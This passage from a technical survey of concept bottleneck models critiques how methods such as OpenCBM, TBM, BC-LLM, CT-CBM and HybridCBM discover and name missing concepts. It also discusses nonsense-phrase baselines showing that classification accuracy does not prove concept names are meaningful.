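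The prototypes work well for classification but tie the features to words only loosely. A photograph of a bird in a tree has the same target as one of the same species on a wire, so the second loss discourages the network from recording the tree. The 200 prototypes also span at most 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in the version of CLIP that Tan and colleagues used. In the other directions, the loss pushes the features towards zero but doesn't help give those directions the meanings they have in CLIP.

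### Rebuilding the weights from words

After training, each class $k$ has a weight vector $v_k$. Given the text embeddings $t_i$ of a user's concepts, OpenCBM finds the coefficients that best reproduce all the weight vectors:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \sum_k \Big\|v_k - \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,t_i\Big\|^2$$

This is ordinary least squares and needs no images or labels, so a user can change the list and get new coefficients almost immediately. The remainder is the weight residual $R_k$, which adds the unnamed term $f \cdot R_k$ to the score of class $k$.

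The fit leaves $R_k$ at right angles to every concept on the list, and therefore to their average. This removes from $R_k$ most of the component that all text embeddings share, which causes one of the faults of the nearest-text rule.

Part of $R_k$ may still lie in directions along which the features do not vary. There must be many such directions, because the ResNet18 produces only 512 numbers before the linear layer maps them into 1,024 dimensions. The search for missing concepts may nevertheless choose words to account for that part of $R_k$.

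### Searching for the missing concepts

The search is a form of matching pursuit. For one class, it starts with the remainder $R_k$ and a pool of candidate phrases:

1. Compute the absolute cosine similarity between the remainder and every candidate, and pick the largest.
2. Find the multiple of that candidate that brings the remainder closest to zero, and subtract it.
3. Move the candidate from the pool to the list of missing concepts.
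4. Stop if the squared length of the remainder is below a tolerance $\epsilon$ or the pool is empty. Otherwise return to step 1.

An example in three dimensions shows how this works. Let the weights of a class be (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and the user's only concept (1, 0, 0). The best coefficient is 0.8, which leaves (0, 0.5, 0.3). The pool contains three candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine with (0, 0.5, 0.3) | Cosine after the first subtraction |
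|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.857 | 0.800 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.926 | already chosen |
| (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 0.606 | 0.566 |

The search selects the second candidate, whose best coefficient is 0.54. Subtracting 0.54 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.176, −0.132). The search then selects the first candidate, with a coefficient of 0.176, which leaves (0, 0, −0.132). The third candidate is at right angles to this remainder and can't reduce it, so the search ends there.

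Yet the two chosen candidates can explain the original remainder completely:

$$0.275\,(0, 1, 0) + 0.375\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0.5, 0.3)$$

The second candidate's coefficient includes its overlap with the first, and the search can't correct this because it has removed the second candidate from the pool. Orthogonal matching pursuit would find the exact solution by refitting. OpenCBM users can repair the coefficients by adding the new names to the concept list and running least squares again, but this doesn't undo any poor word choices the search made.

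The tolerance $\epsilon$ limits the length of the remainder, not the loss of accuracy, and it does not reject weak matches. In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.11 with the nearest of 2,000 other random directions. A meaningless remainder would therefore still get a name, and the subtraction would remove about 1% of the remainder's squared length.

### When the coefficient is negative

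Because the search uses the absolute cosine, it can choose a phrase that points away from the remainder. In the example, the candidate (0, −0.6, −0.8) would also have scored 0.926, with a coefficient of −0.54. When the coefficient is negative, the class score falls as an image matches the phrase more closely. If the search returned "red belly" with a negative coefficient for a yellow bird, the bottleneck would have missed that a red belly is evidence for some other species.

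Negative picks are probably common. Since $R_k$ is at right angles to the average of the user's concepts, its dot products with similar phrases should be a mix of positive and negative. A list of missing concepts without signs can therefore mislead readers, who will naturally take every phrase as a description of the class. Bhalla and colleagues noted that most concepts have no opposite, so readers usually can't turn a negative phrase into a positive one.

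Even with the sign, a coefficient can be interpreted only relative to those of other classes. Adding the same vector to all the weight vectors changes every remainder but no prediction. If "red belly" has a coefficient of −0.2 for one species and −0.5 for all the others, it is evidence for the first species. Subtracting the average weight vector from every $v_k$ before the fit would remove this ambiguity.

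### Accuracy on birds

OpenCBM reached 83.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.9% for the same network trained without the prototypes. Tan and colleagues also report that it beat the label-free CBM, the previous best, by nine points. The prototypes improved the image classifier, but the 83.3% comes from the complete weight vectors, including the unnamed remainder, so it would be the same if nobody had supplied any concepts.

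Tan and colleagues list a linear probe on the same version of CLIP at 75.5%. Yang and colleagues gave exactly this figure for a different CLIP encoder, so the label is probably a mistake. Shang and colleagues measured 72.1% with the encoder Tan and colleagues name.

To test whether text directions mean anything to the new network, Tan and colleagues removed class names from it. For a phrase with embedding $t$, they replaced every weight vector by

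$$\tilde{v}_k = v_k - \frac{v_k \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

which has the same effect as deleting the direction $t$ from the image features. They did this for each of the 200 species names in turn and checked the accuracy on that species. It fell for 173.6 species on average over three checkpoints of the model. Removing "Sooty Albatross", for instance, greatly reduced accuracy on sooty albatrosses and moved the accuracy of other species in both directions. Tan and colleagues explain the exceptions by pointing out that CLIP itself often can't identify these birds from their names.

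The result is good evidence that the text directions overlap with what the classifier uses, but it is less clear how specific those directions are. CUB has at most 30 test photographs per species, and one additional mistake counts as a fall in accuracy. A useful control would be to remove the name of a different species, or a random direction, and count how many classes lose accuracy.

### From 500 phrases to 2,000

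Tan and colleagues next rebuilt the weights from random samples of LaBo's phrases and classified without the remainder. LaBo has 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for CUB. The last column of the table shows how the error would fall if the phrases were random directions. On average, $k$ random directions in $d$ dimensions leave a share $1 - k/d$ of a vector's squared length unexplained, and the column is scaled to match the first row.

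| Sample | Phrases | Accuracy | Squared error, all classes | Error with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 44.1% | 287.67 | 287.67 |
| 6% | 600 | 61.1% | 232.67 | 232.8 |
| 8% | 800 | 64.0% | 138.1 | 123.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 80.3% | 68.1 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 82.94% | 32.35 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that LaBo's list is redundant because a fifth of it gives far higher accuracy than the 71.8% LaBo reached with all 10,000 phrases. But LaBo used CLIP's frozen image features, so much of the difference probably comes from the trained network.

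The number of dimensions could also explain the jump. Accuracy approaches its ceiling just as the sample approaches 1,024 phrases, which is enough to reproduce the weights whatever the words mean. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proved that with $k$ random concept vectors in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error in a linear classifier's outputs is at most proportional to $1 - k/d$. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) found that on the order of $d$ random concepts are enough to keep separable classes separable with high probability.

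From 500 to 600 phrases, the error fell almost exactly as it would for random directions. After that it fell more slowly, presumably because LaBo's phrases resemble each other, so each new one adds less. The first 500 phrases may have done better than random directions, but the scaling of the last column would hide this. With 2,000 phrases the error was still 32.35, either because the sample did not span the whole space or because the optimisation stopped early.

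The accuracy rises in an odd pattern, by 17 points, then 3, then 16, then 3. Random sampling may account for some of this, and repeated draws would show how much. An obvious comparison is missing, with random words or vectors in place of LaBo's phrases. *VLG-CBM* made a similar comparison for a related design, also on CUB with a ResNet18. When each class could use only five concepts, a random concept layer reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the label-free CBM.

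A second experiment has the same problem. Tan and colleagues rebuilt the weights from the first three LaBo phrases for each species and then from the first five. Accuracy on one species, the yellow-breasted chat, rose from 50% to 94.4%, which would fit 9 and then 17 correct answers out of 18. The new phrases included "beautiful yellow color", a sensible description. But the change also lengthened the whole list from 600 phrases to 1,000, so the extra dimensions could have helped as much as the description. In both lists, the phrase most similar to their example photograph was "yellow-breasted chat has a yellow body with black streaks", which contains the name of the species.

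### "Tree" and "melodious song"

For the discovery test, Tan and colleagues took the label-free CBM's concepts as the user's list and searched for missing ones in two pools. One was LaBo's set, and the other was 2,000 phrases a language model gave when asked for the ten most important features of each species. For the yellow-breasted chat, again their example, the first few names included "tree" from LaBo's pool and "melodious song" from the other.

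This is a qualitative result for one species. The paper's main text does not give the phrases' ranks or coefficients, or the accuracy they recovered.

Tan and colleagues suggest the search selects more diverse concepts when the available visual ones do not reproduce the weights accurately. They think these unexpected names could give experts ideas for new knowledge. For example, they would see "melodious song" as a hint for someone who knows the bird to follow up.

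One objection to "melodious song" is that a photograph has no sound, so the network cannot have learned anything about a song. The search uses no images and only compares a vector of weights with text embeddings. Of 2,000 phrases, "melodious song" best fitted the part of the weights still unexplained at that step. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the classifier detects a feature with that name, since the phrase could have been chosen only because adding another direction improved the fit.

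The direction might still correspond to something visible. Captions of songbird photographs sometimes mention singing, so CLIP may place "melodious song" near pictures of small perching birds. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) studied this kind of association by training a language model to write descriptions that CLIP scores as close to the images of a class. For CUB, 36% of the descriptions that contained any information about the species described nothing visible, only things such as where a bird lives.

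Non-visual descriptions can help a model classify, but the effect varies between models. On CUB, CLIP scored 50.4% with non-visual descriptions alone, 53.4% with visual ones and 51.5% with generic phrases such as "a photo of a". CLIPA, a later model of the same type, scored 76.4% with non-visual descriptions and 73.3% with visual ones. "Melodious song" could therefore help to separate songbirds from gulls, but it seems less likely to separate a chat from a warbler, since both are songbirds.

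The name is also doubtful as a description of the bird. The *Yellow-breasted Chat* page in the online guide All About Birds lists whistles, cackles, chuckles and gurgles, though it compares their flow to improvised jazz. Audubon's *Yellow-breasted Chat* describes the song as a bizarre series of hoots, whistles and clucks. An expert who believed the hint would probably learn something false. But if the coefficient was negative, "melodious song" lowers the model's score for a chat, which fits Audubon's description fairly well.

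"Tree" is easier to defend because trees appear in photographs of birds. It may describe the background rather than the bird, although All About Birds places the chat in dense thickets. Tan and colleagues can investigate this by deleting the direction "tree" from the weights and checking whether the model still recognises chats. Comparing photographs of chats in trees with photographs of chats on the ground would be more direct, because CLIP's text direction for "tree" may not capture everything the network uses to represent a tree.

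Removing non-visual phrases from the pool would prevent names like "melodious song", but the search would then match the same gap in the weights to the next-best phrase. A name for something visible would look more convincing but might not be more accurate.

### What a new name changes

In Res-CBM, a new word can raise accuracy because it gives the class layer information that it lacked. OpenCBM's classifier has all its information before the search begins, so naming part of $R_k$ only moves that part from the unnamed term of the score to the named one. As long as the model keeps the remainder, its predictions stay the same however many words the search finds. A new name can raise accuracy only if the user drops the remainder and classifies with the words alone.

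Res-CBM trains each new vector on the classification errors, whereas OpenCBM trains the image network once, before anyone supplies concepts. Each step of OpenCBM's search then takes only one dot product per candidate, so it needs far less computation than Res-CBM. However, the search can choose a phrase because it shortens the remainder in a direction that hardly affects the predictions.

Res-CBM adds a concept that all classes share and trains a weight for each class, while OpenCBM searches each class's remainder separately, so it could name the same missing feature "tree" for one species and "woodland" for another. To use a new word for every class in OpenCBM, a user has to add it to the common list and repeat the least-squares fit, which also changes the coefficients of the older concepts.

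*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) groups OpenCBM with models that let users choose their own concepts, rather than with methods that discover them. That grouping fits what Tan and colleagues tested most thoroughly. For discovery, searching one class at a time is poorly suited to cases where two classes get the same concept scores, as with the televisions and computers. The first words the search finds could name properties the two classes share, such as a screen. Searching the difference $R_{\mathrm{computer}} - R_{\mathrm{television}}$ would cancel the shared part and look for a name for what separates them.

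## 2023 to 2026: language models that propose or write missing concepts

Res-CBM and OpenCBM can only choose names from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a language model can write a phrase that isn't in one. Label-free CBM and LaBo had already used GPT-3 to write concepts before training. From 2023, researchers also asked language models to propose concepts that would correct a classifier's mistakes, or to describe a learned vector in words. Much of this work classifies text instead of images.

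### Text bottleneck models: learning from misclassified reviews

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) built the text bottleneck model (TBM) in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Each of its concepts is a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?" GPT-4 answers each question for every text. In this example, "wide variety" counts as +1, "low variety" as −1, and anything else as 0. A linear layer predicts the label, such as a star rating, from these numbers.

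The concept list starts empty, and the method runs for 30 rounds:

1. Find training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model gets wrong.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, a description of the task and the existing concepts, and ask for a new concept.
3. Have GPT-4 correct any ambiguous wording or formatting errors.
4. Have GPT-4 answer the new question for the training texts, then retrain the linear layer.
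5. Keep the concept if it improves the model by a set margin on 100 randomly chosen training texts.

Suppose the list contains only "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality". A three-star review praises both but complains of a limited menu, while a five-star review praises both and the choice of dishes. The two reviews get the same concept scores, so the bottleneck model can't tell them apart, like the televisions and computers earlier. With both reviews in its prompt, GPT-4 can propose "Menu Variety".

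On three datasets of positive and negative texts, TBM averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the same task and 84.0% for GPT-4 given ten labelled examples. On six other datasets, TBM averaged 74.5% and the fine-tuned model 82.3%. The gap was widest for fake news, where TBM reached 75.5% and the fine-tuned model 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers depend on each other, which a linear layer cannot represent. For instance, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

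Some of the accuracy comes from questions that nearly restate the task. The concept "Customer Recommendation" greatly reduced the error in predicting restaurant ratings, but whether a customer recommends a restaurant is almost the same question as how many stars they gave it. Three of the authors rated the concepts for six datasets and found that 15% performed the classification task directly, 25% repeated earlier concepts, and only 1% were irrelevant. GPT-4 evidently stays on topic more reliably than it produces questions that explain something new.

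The answers can also be unreliable. The median correlation between GPT-4's answers and those of crowd workers was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. One poor concept was "Fact Checking", for which GPT-4 judged whether a text could be checked without access to outside sources.

The test in step 5 is fairly weak because it uses training texts, so a concept can pass by matching an accidental pattern in them. Ludan and colleagues traced overfitting on one small dataset to such concepts. Once a concept is on the list, later rounds don't remove it.

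### BC-LLM: replacing one question at a time

In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), Feng, Kothari and colleagues object that a language model can review only a few misclassified examples at a time, which leads to poor proposals. Their method, BC-LLM, summarises the data first. It keeps a fixed number $K$ of yes-or-no questions and can replace any of them.

For images, a language model begins by listing short descriptors of each picture, such as "red head". The method uses these to choose the initial questions, and then repeats the following steps:

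1. Remove one of the $K$ questions.
2. Select a random half of the training images. Fit a classifier to the remaining questions and the descriptors together, and note which descriptors have the most influence.
3. Give these descriptors to the language model and ask for ten candidate questions, with a probability for each.
4. Have the language model answer all ten questions about each image in a single query.
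5. Draw one candidate and use the other half of the images to accept or reject it.

The classifier in step 2 already includes the remaining questions, so the top descriptors indicate what those questions miss. In a medical example, the descriptors "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" might lead to the question "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"

With a single candidate, the rule for acceptance is simple. Let $c$ be the current list and $c'$ the list with the candidate in place of the removed question. Write $y_S$ for the labels of the half used in step 2 and $y_H$ for the held-out labels. The method accepts the candidate with probability

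$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_H \mid y_S, c')}{p(y_H \mid y_S, c)}\right\}$$

These probabilities measure how well each list predicts the held-out labels after learning from the first half. If the candidate raises the log-probability of the held-out labels by 2, the ratio is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the method always accepts it. If the candidate lowers the log-probability by 2, the method still accepts it with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. Sometimes accepting a worse question lets the search escape lists that no single replacement can improve.

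The method splits the data so that the labels can overrule the language model. The general rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, also takes into account how likely the language model was to propose each question. With $Q$ for that probability, the ratio is

$$\frac{p(c' \mid y)\,Q(c)}{p(c \mid y)\,Q(c')}, \qquad p(c' \mid y) \propto p(y_H \mid y_S, c')\;p(c' \mid y_S)$$

If the language model proposes questions exactly as often as the first half of the data justifies, $Q(c')$ cancels $p(c' \mid y_S)$ and $Q(c)$ cancels $p(c \mid y_S)$, leaving only the held-out evidence. If the language model had used all the labels, everything would cancel and the method would accept every proposal. Without any labels, most proposals would be irrelevant and the search would take much longer.

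Language models don't propose questions with such exact frequencies, and Feng and colleagues proved a theorem that doesn't require them to. It ranks each list by the best prediction it allows,

$$L(c) = \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\log p(Y \mid X, \theta, c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the class weights. As the number of training examples grows, the share of time that a long search spends on the best list tends to one. Badly estimated probabilities do no lasting harm, because the held-out evidence against a worse list grows in proportion to the amount of data.

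The theorem assumes that, whatever the current list, the language model has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of proposing a concept from the best list that is still absent. It also assumes that this concept is the best single replacement available, which may not hold if two concepts are useful only together. The result applies to a search that runs indefinitely, whereas the experiments went through the list at most five times.

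"Best" also refers to the language model's answers, not to the wording of the questions. If the model answers a question about beaks from the feathers, the theorem still applies to those answers even though the concept's name is wrong.

Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on the CUB photographs, which they divided into 37 small tasks of telling apart species in the same family. They did not tell the language model that the labels were bird species. Each classifier had between 4 and 10 questions. The table gives mean accuracy with two language models:

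| How the method finds concepts | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| One round of proposals from the descriptors | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Repeated proposals from misclassified images | 53.8% | 64.0% |

For comparison, a bottleneck with 312 human-annotated attributes reached 65.8%, and an image network with a retrained last layer reached 66.4%. BC-LLM scored highest, but each figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so most of the intervals overlap. The ranking of the two simpler methods also reversed when the language model changed. The method in the bottom row uses the same idea as TBM but ran for only 10 rounds.

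A simulation gives clearer evidence that the method finds the right concepts. Feng and colleagues took real clinical notes and generated an outcome from five facts in them, such as whether the patient smoked or was unemployed. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true questions, and it recovered more of those questions than the alternatives did. Several wordings of the smoking question remained plausible, which is reasonable because their answers were nearly the same.

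### CT-CBM: adding concepts until the residual stops helping

TBM and BC-LLM need a language model to answer questions about every new input. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, which uses a language model only to prepare the training data. CT-CBM adds a concept layer to the embedding $f(x)$ of an already trained text classifier, such as BERT.

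The method builds its candidate bank by having a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, list the topics of each text. It then groups similar topics and has Gemma name each group. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" might both go into a group called "supernatural entities". The vector $\gamma_c$ of a concept is the mean embedding of the texts that contain the concept minus the mean embedding of the texts that don't.

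Each candidate then gets two scores. Importance measures how much the original classifier uses the concept's direction:

$$i(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_x\ \big|\gamma_c \cdot a(x)\big|$$

Here $a(x)$ divides the classifier's output for the correct class among the entries of the embedding, using integrated gradients. Identifiability, $g(c)$, measures how well the direction detects the concept. The method marks a text as containing the concept if $\gamma_c \cdot f(x)$ is above the median, then scores these marks against Gemma's annotations with F1, which combines precision and recall. The final score is $i(c) \times g(c)$.

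This score is unfair to rare concepts because the median rule marks half of all texts. If a concept occurs in only 5% of them, at most 10% of the marks can be correct, so its F1 score can't exceed about 0.18, even if $\gamma_c$ ranks the texts perfectly. But a rare concept may be the one that separates two similar classes.

CT-CBM begins with enough high-scoring concepts to cover 99% of the training texts and then adds more in rounds. It groups concepts that tend to occur in the same texts and draws from different groups to limit repetition. In each round, it compares a model that has only named concepts with a version that also has an unnamed linear layer on the embedding, like the one in PCBM-h. It stops when

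$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{named}} \ge (1 - \epsilon)\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{with\ residual}}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.05$$

and discards the unnamed layer. With a residual version at 90%, the rule would accept 85.5%, so "complete" can still mean a gap of 4.5 points.

In practice, the gap was usually much smaller. The table gives results with BERT, for which Bhan and colleagues used an earlier method's procedure to get the concept annotations. For the last column, they replaced the importance score with random numbers and averaged ten runs.

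| Dataset | BERT | CT-CBM (concepts) | Random importance (concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% (12) | 90.5% (13.5) |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% (18) | 99.5% (18.9) |
| Movie genres | 91.7% | 92.7% (14) | 91.7% (14.1) |
| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 96.1% (13) | not tested |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% (15) | not tested |

The competing methods needed between 41 and 78 concepts for similar accuracy. The completeness ratio of Yeh and colleagues is 0.99 on AG News, which has four topics, but only 0.86 on the medical abstracts, which have five classes. If the stopping rule also held on the test set, the residual version reached at most 59.7% on the medical abstracts, three points below the original classifier. CT-CBM measures completeness against its own residual version, so it can stop early if that version is weak.

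The random control suggests that choosing important concepts contributes little to accuracy or to the short list. The importance score did help the concept layer detect its concepts. Detection F1 was 92.9 with the score and 78.6 without it on DBpedia, and 84.5 and 71.9 on films. The score made almost no difference on AG News.

CT-CBM also computes its scores from the original classifier rather than from what the current concept list leaves unexplained. The residual layer determines when to stop adding concepts, but not which concept to add next.

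Some of the names are too vague to help much. When Bhan and colleagues changed "stock" to "man" in a business story, the model's prediction switched to "Sport", and the active concept changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". The change in concept is easy to read but doesn't obviously explain why the prediction became "Sport".

### HybridCBM: turning a vector into a phrase

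HybridCBM, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, learns missing concepts as vectors, then uses a language model to name them. It combines a static bank of GPT-3.5 phrases with a dynamic bank of learned vectors, and the two banks are the same size by default. Unlike in Res-CBM, each learned vector belongs to one class.

Apart from the classification loss, three losses shape the vectors:

- A discriminability loss pulls each vector towards images of its own class and away from images of other classes.
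- An orthogonality loss pushes the vectors away from each other and from the static phrases.
- An alignment loss makes the learned vectors as a group resemble the embeddings of the static phrases.

The discriminability loss also includes the class name. Liu and colleagues borrow label-free CBM's cutoff of 0.85 as a limit on a vector's similarity to the class name. But their loss for images of the vector's own class contains $|0.85 - \cos|$, which also pulls the vector towards the class name when the similarity is below 0.85. After training, the average vector of a class had a similarity of 0.40 to the class name, compared with 0.19 for the GPT-3.5 phrases. Some of the learned concepts may therefore partly encode the class itself, like the concepts in TBM that restate the task.

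To name the vectors, Liu and colleagues train a translator with GPT-2's architecture to reverse CLIP's text encoder, so that it turns an embedding back into the matching text. They train it on about 567,000 image captions, 595,000 ConceptNet entries and 577,000 generated concepts. After the classifier is finished, the translator writes a phrase for each learned vector.

For a palm warbler, the learned concepts included "yellowish throat", "high-pitched in the trees" and "lays 3-5 eggs". Only the first describes something a photograph of the bird would normally show. The translator can write phrases that are on no list, but it also writes phrases for vectors with no clear meaning. A simple check would be to embed the phrase with CLIP and measure how close the embedding is to the original vector.

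Liu and colleagues checked the names with two other language models, using the bird photographs. GPT-3.5 judged that 32.8% of the translated phrases fitted one of the classes, compared with 38.3% of the GPT-3.5 phrases selected by LaBo's method. GPT-4o was given images with their five strongest concepts and instructed to accept a phrase with "any form of relationship" to the image. Even so, it accepted only 46.2% of the translated phrases and 48.5% of the selected ones.

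The extra losses account for nearly all of this, since almost no phrase passed without them. The discriminability loss raised the share that passed to 34.8%, and adding the alignment loss raised it to 46.2%. The test only compares the phrase with the picture, so it does not measure whether the learned vector responds to what the phrase describes.

Accuracy rose steadily with the share of learned vectors. The figures below are averages over ten datasets, with ten concepts per class in total:

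| Share of learned vectors | Other concepts selected by LaBo's method | Other concepts chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.27% | 82.88% |
| 20% | 85.47% | 85.28% |
| 40% | 86.28% | 86.30% |
| 60% | 86.51% | 86.62% |
| 100% | 87.13% | 87.13% |

The linear probe reached 87.09%. Replacing a fifth of the phrases with learned vectors made up much of the difference, and once two fifths were replaced, it no longer mattered how the remaining phrases were chosen. But the finished model keeps the vectors, so its accuracy doesn't depend on what the translator writes. On six of the ten datasets, the concepts also outnumber the embedding's 768 entries, so high accuracy is weak evidence of what they mean.

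Liu and colleagues replaced the learned vectors in the classifier with captions that the translator wrote for sampled training images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.7%, compared with 68.4% for HybridCBM. The gap shows that text from this translator is not a ready substitute for the vectors. It doesn't measure how much the vectors' names leave out, because the captions describe whole images and not the vectors.

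### Missing concepts in medical images

A plausible but invented concept name is a bigger problem in medicine, where a doctor might act on it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* that concepts from language models often differ from the evidence doctors use for diagnosis. They therefore return to a fixed concept bank, which they build from medical literature.

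The model learns the concepts that experts annotated, along with new ones that a separate module finds in the bank. It uses attention to pick out the image features relevant to the annotated concepts, each of which has its own small network. Wang and colleagues report that the model outperformed earlier ones at detecting concepts and diagnosing disease.

The names in a concept bank drawn from the literature are likely all real medical terms, but a term can still be wrong for the image, and an unannotated term has no labels to correct the error. Hiding one annotated concept during training would test for such errors directly. If the module found the hidden concept again, its scores for that concept could be compared with the experts' labels.

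### Cost, invented names and the use of the residual

The methods differ most in what they do with the errors that the current concepts leave:

| Method | Cost of another candidate | Main risk for the name | Use of the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | One GPT-4 answer per text | Restates the label | Guide the proposal and judge it |
| BC-LLM | A tenth of a query per image | Answers rely on knowledge, not the image | Guide the proposal and judge it |
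| CT-CBM | A few calculations on stored embeddings | Vague group names | Decide when to stop |
| HybridCBM | Training one vector and translating it | Invented or non-visual phrases | Shape the vector but not its name |

TBM needs 7,500 GPT-4 answers to test 30 candidates on 250 texts, which is why Ludan and colleagues used small samples. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) criticises TBM for this limit. BC-LLM needs fewer queries per candidate because it puts ten questions in each query. With a list of five questions and five passes through it, BC-LLM tests 250 candidates with 25 queries per image. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that would still be 32 million queries, and five questions would be far too few for 1,000 classes. Feng and colleagues say their method costs less than models with hundreds of concepts, but this applies only if a language model scores those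 concepts, since CLIP can score another phrase with one dot product per image.

BC-LLM's held-out test helps filter out non-visual concepts. A photograph doesn't show how many eggs a bird lays, so if a language model answers only from the photograph, its answers to that question won't predict the species and the method will usually reject the question. But a capable model might recognise the bird and answer using facts about the species from its training. The question would then pass the test because the answer reveals the class. Feng and colleagues hid the class names from the prompt, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the model may still recognise the bird in the photograph.

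## 2023 to 2026: tests of whether the names are right

A question about a bird's eggs can help a classifier even though the photograph shows no eggs. The problem is broader for CLIP scores, because if the list is long enough, the scores for almost any words carry enough information to identify the class. High accuracy therefore can't show that the words fit the images. From 2023 on, researchers measured this effect by replacing concepts with nonsense. They also tested the names more directly by comparing concept scores with human labels.

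### Two arbitrary words

Suppose that image embeddings have only two entries, $f = (f_1, f_2)$, and that a linear probe tells cats from dogs by the sign of $f_1 - f_2$. A bottleneck model has two concepts that have nothing to do with pets: "invoice", with the text embedding (0.8, 0.6), and "Tuesday", with (0.6, 0.8). The concept scores are

$$c_1 = 0.8 f_1 + 0.6 f_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_2$$

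If the class layer gives "invoice" a weight of 5 and "Tuesday" a weight of −5, it computes

$$5c_1 - 5c_2 = f_1 - f_2$$

The model now predicts exactly what the probe predicts, and its explanation for a cat is that the photograph fits "invoice" better than "Tuesday".

The same holds for $d$ linearly independent concepts in $d$ dimensions. The class layer is then $A = PW^+$, where $P$ is the probe's weight matrix and $W^+$ undoes multiplication by $W$.

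Training may not reach this solution. "Invoice" and "Tuesday" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so their weights have to be five times as large as the probe's. CLIP's text embeddings also share a common component, so undoing $W$ takes large weights that mostly cancel out, and a penalty on the weights discourages such large values.

Shang and colleagues suggest using at least $\log_2 n$ concepts, where $n$ is the number of classes, but fewer than $d$. For CIFAR-100 and their CLIP encoder, that means 7 to 1,023 concepts. The lower bound assumes yes-or-no concepts, seven of which give 128 combinations, enough for 100 classes. It also assumes that all images of a class share one combination, which few visible properties would satisfy. Graded scores could in principle separate the classes with fewer concepts, so the lower bound isn't a strict minimum.

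A list of slightly fewer than $d$ concepts is hardly safer than a list of $d$. The error bound for random concept vectors in *VLG-CBM* is proportional to $1 - k/d$, so it falls linearly as the number of concepts $k$ grows, with no jump at $d$. The bound is also pessimistic, because it treats the embeddings as if they varied in every direction as much as in their most variable one. If the embeddings of real images vary mainly in a few hundred directions, a few hundred random words may be enough to make the error small.

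### Nonsense phrases against GPT-3

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tried this on eight datasets with a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 entries. They made nonsense phrases by drawing one to five words at random from the English vocabulary, and compared them with visual features that GPT-3 had written for the classes. In both cases they trained a linear layer on the CLIP scores. The table gives accuracy for lists of 4 and 512 phrases:

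| Dataset | 4 nonsense | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 nonsense | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Birds (CUB) | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |

With 512 phrases, using GPT-3's knowledge of the classes improved accuracy over nonsense phrases by less than a point on three of these datasets and by about three points on the birds. On a dataset of 101 dishes, the nonsense phrases were very slightly more accurate. Halving the number of nonsense phrases to 256 reduced accuracy on the birds only a little, but cutting it to 64 reduced accuracy sharply.

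Yan and colleagues suspect that nonsense works because the embeddings of random texts are nearly at right angles to each other. Linear independence is enough for the algebra, but right angles keep the necessary weights small. They also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings", which did better than nonsense in short lists and worse in long ones. A related vocabulary evidently helps in short lists, but long ones benefit more from phrases that point in many directions.

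The results for four phrases partly reflect how Yan and colleagues selected from GPT-3's phrases. Their search first learns a few vectors using the classification loss and a penalty that keeps the vectors close to the distribution of text embeddings. It then replaces each vector with the nearest unused phrase and trains the class layer on the phrases' own scores. The accuracy therefore comes from the phrases' scores, unlike in HybridCBM, which keeps its learned vectors. With eight phrases, the search reached 31.67% accuracy on the birds, compared with 7.02% for eight GPT-3 phrases drawn at random. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features and ran the same search, accuracy was still 19.64%.

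So the search did more for accuracy than the quality of the phrases did. In any method that finds a direction from a classifier's errors and then looks up the nearest phrase, a good direction can make a mediocre phrase look useful. Human raters noticed less of a difference. When shown two sets of four attributes for CIFAR-10, they preferred the searched set in 31.6% of their votes and a random set in 19.0%, and called the rest ties.

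### A cap of five concepts per class

If nonsense needs a long list to succeed, shortening the list should expose it. *VLG-CBM* proposes a cap on the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. For a class layer $A$ with $K$ classes,

$$\mathrm{NEC}(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[A_{kj} \neq 0]$$

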